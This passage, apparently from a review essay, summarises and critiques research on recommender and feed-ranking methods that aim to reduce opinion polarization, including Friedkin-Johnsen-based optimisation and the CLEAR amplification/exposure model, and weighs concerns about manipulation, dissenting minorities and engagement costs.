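Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, start from clicks instead. Their recommender chooses a position between −1 and 1 for the article that each user sees. Users influence each other as in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and the article also pulls on their opinions. The recommender minimises

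$$-\,\text{expected clicks} + \gamma \times \text{polarization cost}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the platform cares about polarization. In the experiments, the polarization cost is the sum of squared distances by which opinions lie beyond −0.5 or 0.5. It measures extremity, not spread, so two camps at −0.5 and 0.5 have no cost at all.

The recommender keeps each user's article position fixed for 60 steps and records how often they click. A neural network estimates opinions from these click rates. A Kalman filter, a standard method for updating estimates from noisy data, estimates how much the article shown to each user changes every other user's opinion. If Ben listens to Ana, showing Ana a more moderate article moderates both their opinions, and the recommender accounts for both changes when it chooses her next article.

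Chandrasekaran and colleagues say that their design relies solely on clicks, but that is true only once the design is running. To train the neural networks, they simulated 500 trials in which every user saw fixed random positions for 100 steps and then reported their opinion. To get this data, a real platform would have to show people random articles for a long time and then survey them.

In small simulations with 15 users, the recommender had a 9.3% lower polarization cost and 1.3% more clicks than a version that ignored the users' influence on each other. The method would be hard to scale up because it needs an influence estimate for every ordered pair of users, which means 225 estimates for 15 users but a trillion for a million users.

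A simpler approach uses the network without predicting how it will react. In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, the recommender averages a user's opinion with those of everyone who can influence them within $d$ steps of the network. It recommends the five content creators whose opinions are closest to this average, and the user picks one. With $d=0$, it uses only the user's own opinion. If Ana is at 0.8 and the average within three steps of her is 0.3, setting $d=3$ gives her creators near 0.3. Creators also adapt to their audiences, so the recommendations change what they produce.

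In a simulation with 600 users and 50 creators, matching recommendations to users' own opinions ($d=0$) produced distinct clusters around creators. Setting $d=6$ reduced the clustering but made users much less satisfied, while $d=3$ reduced it sharply and lowered satisfaction only slightly. Clustering was also lower with $d=3$ than with $d=0$ on a Facebook network of 4,039 users with synthetic opinions. The best value of $d$ may not carry over to a large platform. Users in the simulation had 11 contacts on average, so three steps could reach up to $11^3 = 1{,}331$ people if their contacts did not overlap, which is more than the whole population. The recommender also needs every user's opinion as input.

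### Who posts and who reads

The Poster-Observer model of Theologis and colleagues has separate probabilities of posting ($p_i$) and reading ($q_i$). Suppose Ana has innate opinion 0, gives it half her weight, and follows only Ben, who always expresses 1. Whenever she sees a post from him, her opinion moves to 0.5. In each round when she doesn't, the other half of her weight goes to her own last opinion, so her opinion halves, to 0.25, then 0.125, and so on. If she sees a post in half of the rounds, her opinion averages 0.33 but keeps changing.

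Theologis and colleagues prove that opinions do not settle if innate opinions differ, every user posts and reads in some rounds but not all, and a chain of ties connects everyone. If opinions did settle, a user who skipped a round would have to stay in place even though only their innate opinion was pulling on them, so they would already have to be expressing that opinion. The same would have to be true of everyone, but then reading a post from someone with a different opinion would move a user again. Instead, the probability distribution of opinions settles.

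Expected polarization per person is the spread of users' long-run average opinions, plus the average variance of each user's opinion around its own long-run average, minus the variance of the population's mean opinion. Two contacts with the same long-run opinion can still disagree in a given round, but they disagree less if their opinions fluctuate together.

Theologis and colleagues then ask how a platform should change $p$ and $q$ to minimise $P+D$, with a cap on the total change. They call this problem CLEAR (Conflict Limitation via Exposure and Amplification Regulation) and interpret $p_i$ as how much the platform amplifies a user and $q_i$ as how much it exposes the user to others. Their algorithm simulates how opinions evolve, works backwards to find how much each probability contributed to $P+D$, adjusts the probabilities and scales down the changes to fit the cap.

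In their tests, the most influential 1% of users posted in 90% of rounds and read in 10%. The bottom 90% did the reverse, and the remaining 9% did each half the time. The researchers assigned the innate opinions themselves and let the probabilities change by a total of 0.4 per user on average. On five networks, the index fell by 13% to 19% when the population had two camps and by 19% to 30% when opinions were spread evenly.

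The algorithm used 61% to 72% of its allowance to change posting probabilities. With two camps on Pokec, a network of 1.3 million users, changing only the posting probabilities lowered the index by 11%, changing only the reading probabilities lowered it by 3%, and changing both lowered it by 17%. Theologis and colleagues conclude that changing amplification is much more effective than changing exposure. But their starting values favour this result. Nine users in ten already read in 90% of rounds, so more reading could raise the influence they receive by at most a ninth. They post in only 10% of rounds, so their posting can increase much more. Random changes to both probabilities lowered the index by 4%, more than the best changes to reading alone.

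The algorithm made users with extreme opinions read more and post less, and it amplified moderate users. It also raised the posting probability of the quiet 90% by about 0.2, so they would post about three times as often. A platform can show a person's posts to more of their followers, but it cannot make the person write more posts or make a busy celebrity read, so it only partly controls the model's two levers.

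### Is a smaller spread better?

All these methods treat lower polarization as an improvement, but $P$ falls whenever a minority gives up its view. Suppose 90 people think a medicine is safe (opinion 0) and ten think it is dangerous (opinion 1). The average is 0.1 and $P$ is 9. Influence along two-way ties keeps the average fixed, so if it brought everyone into agreement, each person in the majority would move by 0.1 and each dissenter by 0.9. $P$ would fall to zero whether the dissenters were wrong or were the first to notice a real danger.

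There is a good reply to this objection for questions that have a correct answer. For any true value $\theta$,

$$\sum_i (z_i-\theta)^2 = P + n(\bar z-\theta)^2$$

If the average opinion doesn't change, lowering $P$ always reduces the population's total squared error, wherever the truth lies. For example, if the medicine is dangerous ($\theta = 1$), agreement at 0.1 reduces the error from 90 to 81, but it leaves nobody who is convinced of the danger and could persuade the others. The reduction also isn't guaranteed when influence runs one way, because the average can then move away from the truth. Many political disagreements are about values, and it is unclear what the truth would be in those cases.

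Miyauchi, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Algorithmic Interventions in Opinion Dynamics*, describe the field's aim as steering collective opinion towards "desirable outcomes" and note that collective pressure can be beneficial. Someone has to decide which outcomes are desirable, and choosing which index to minimise is part of that decision. In Theologis and colleagues' simulation of two camps with innate opinions 0 and 1, polarization per person was highest, at about 0.25, when one camp neither posted nor read, and disagreement was close to zero. When that camp always did both, polarization fell to about 0.20 and disagreement rose to its maximum of about 0.02. Because polarization is much larger than disagreement, minimising their sum favours contact between the camps, which exposes people to more disagreement. Theologis and colleagues suggest that a platform could weight the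 two terms differently.

### Built-in support for exposure

In an averaging model, contact moves opponents' opinions closer together, so the optimisers recommend more of it than they might if the model included repulsion. Cinus and colleagues list the lack of such a backfire effect among the limitations of their work. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, notes that the effects of personalization depend on both the algorithm and how people change their opinions. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to validate models in this field.

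Defenders of averaging can point to the weak evidence for repulsion and to the Friedkin-Johnsen model's record in experiments with people, which *Countering Election Sway* cites. The one-way model is also more cautious than the objection suggests, because it would show Ana, at 0.8, a neutral account rather than one at −0.9. On the 100-point scale that Keijzer, Mäs and Flache used in their Dutch experiment, the neutral account is 40 points from her and the account at −0.9 is 85 points away. They estimated that arguments stop attracting readers at a distance of about 80 points, so the neutral account would attract her and the other would repel her slightly. The advice to show partisans moderate accounts may therefore hold up with or without repulsion, although nobody has tested this ranker on real users.

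### Steering people's opinions

A platform that ranks posts to reduce polarization is trying to change what its users think, and most of these methods require it to estimate each user's political opinions first. The same mathematics can serve other purposes. Sun and colleagues use one sampling technique both to reduce $P+D$ and to solve an "Opinion Minimization Problem", where the goal is to push overall opinion in one direction. *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention* (2025) treats changes to the network as a means of manipulation.

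One reply is that rankers already change opinions. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching users to X's ranked feed moved their attitudes in a conservative direction, so a ranker can change opinions even if its formula ignores them. This is a reason to examine every ranker's effects, but it doesn't show that users would agree to a ranker designed to change their views.

Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that minimising polarization directly may infringe on users' freedom of expression. Their method shows people only accounts they already follow, which respects readers' choices to some extent. People who post have less protection, since an account that rarely appears in its followers' feeds loses most of its audience. The solutions to CLEAR go further by reducing some users' reach because their opinions are extreme.

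A platform could instead announce the goal and let users opt in. This would weaken the effect, but perhaps by less than the share of users who don't opt in. In the earlier two-camp example, when half the users got the new ranker, average opinions in each camp moved 57% as far as when everyone got it, because the other half also moderated. However, the users who opt in might already be moderate.

### The cost in engagement

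In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' simulation, a higher $\gamma$ lowered the polarization cost with little loss of clicks. They attribute this to about half of their simulated users clicking most on articles close to their own opinion, including moderate ones. They expect a larger loss if every user preferred extreme articles.

Cinus and colleagues' approach preserves the total weight that their model gives to each user's feed. They write that it "preserves the total engagement of each user", but this assumes that people will read the new feed as much as the old one. Guess and colleagues' experiment suggests otherwise, since people who got a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. The experiment tested a different change to the feed, but it shows that users' time depends on the ranking.

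De Pasquale and colleagues reply that the loss depends on the period over which the platform measures it. Requiring balance in every recommendation may reduce engagement considerably in the short term. A platform could instead add balance to its objective and optimise over a longer period, which might keep more users satisfied and stop creators from leaving. The simulations described here cannot test this argument because their users never leave the platform.
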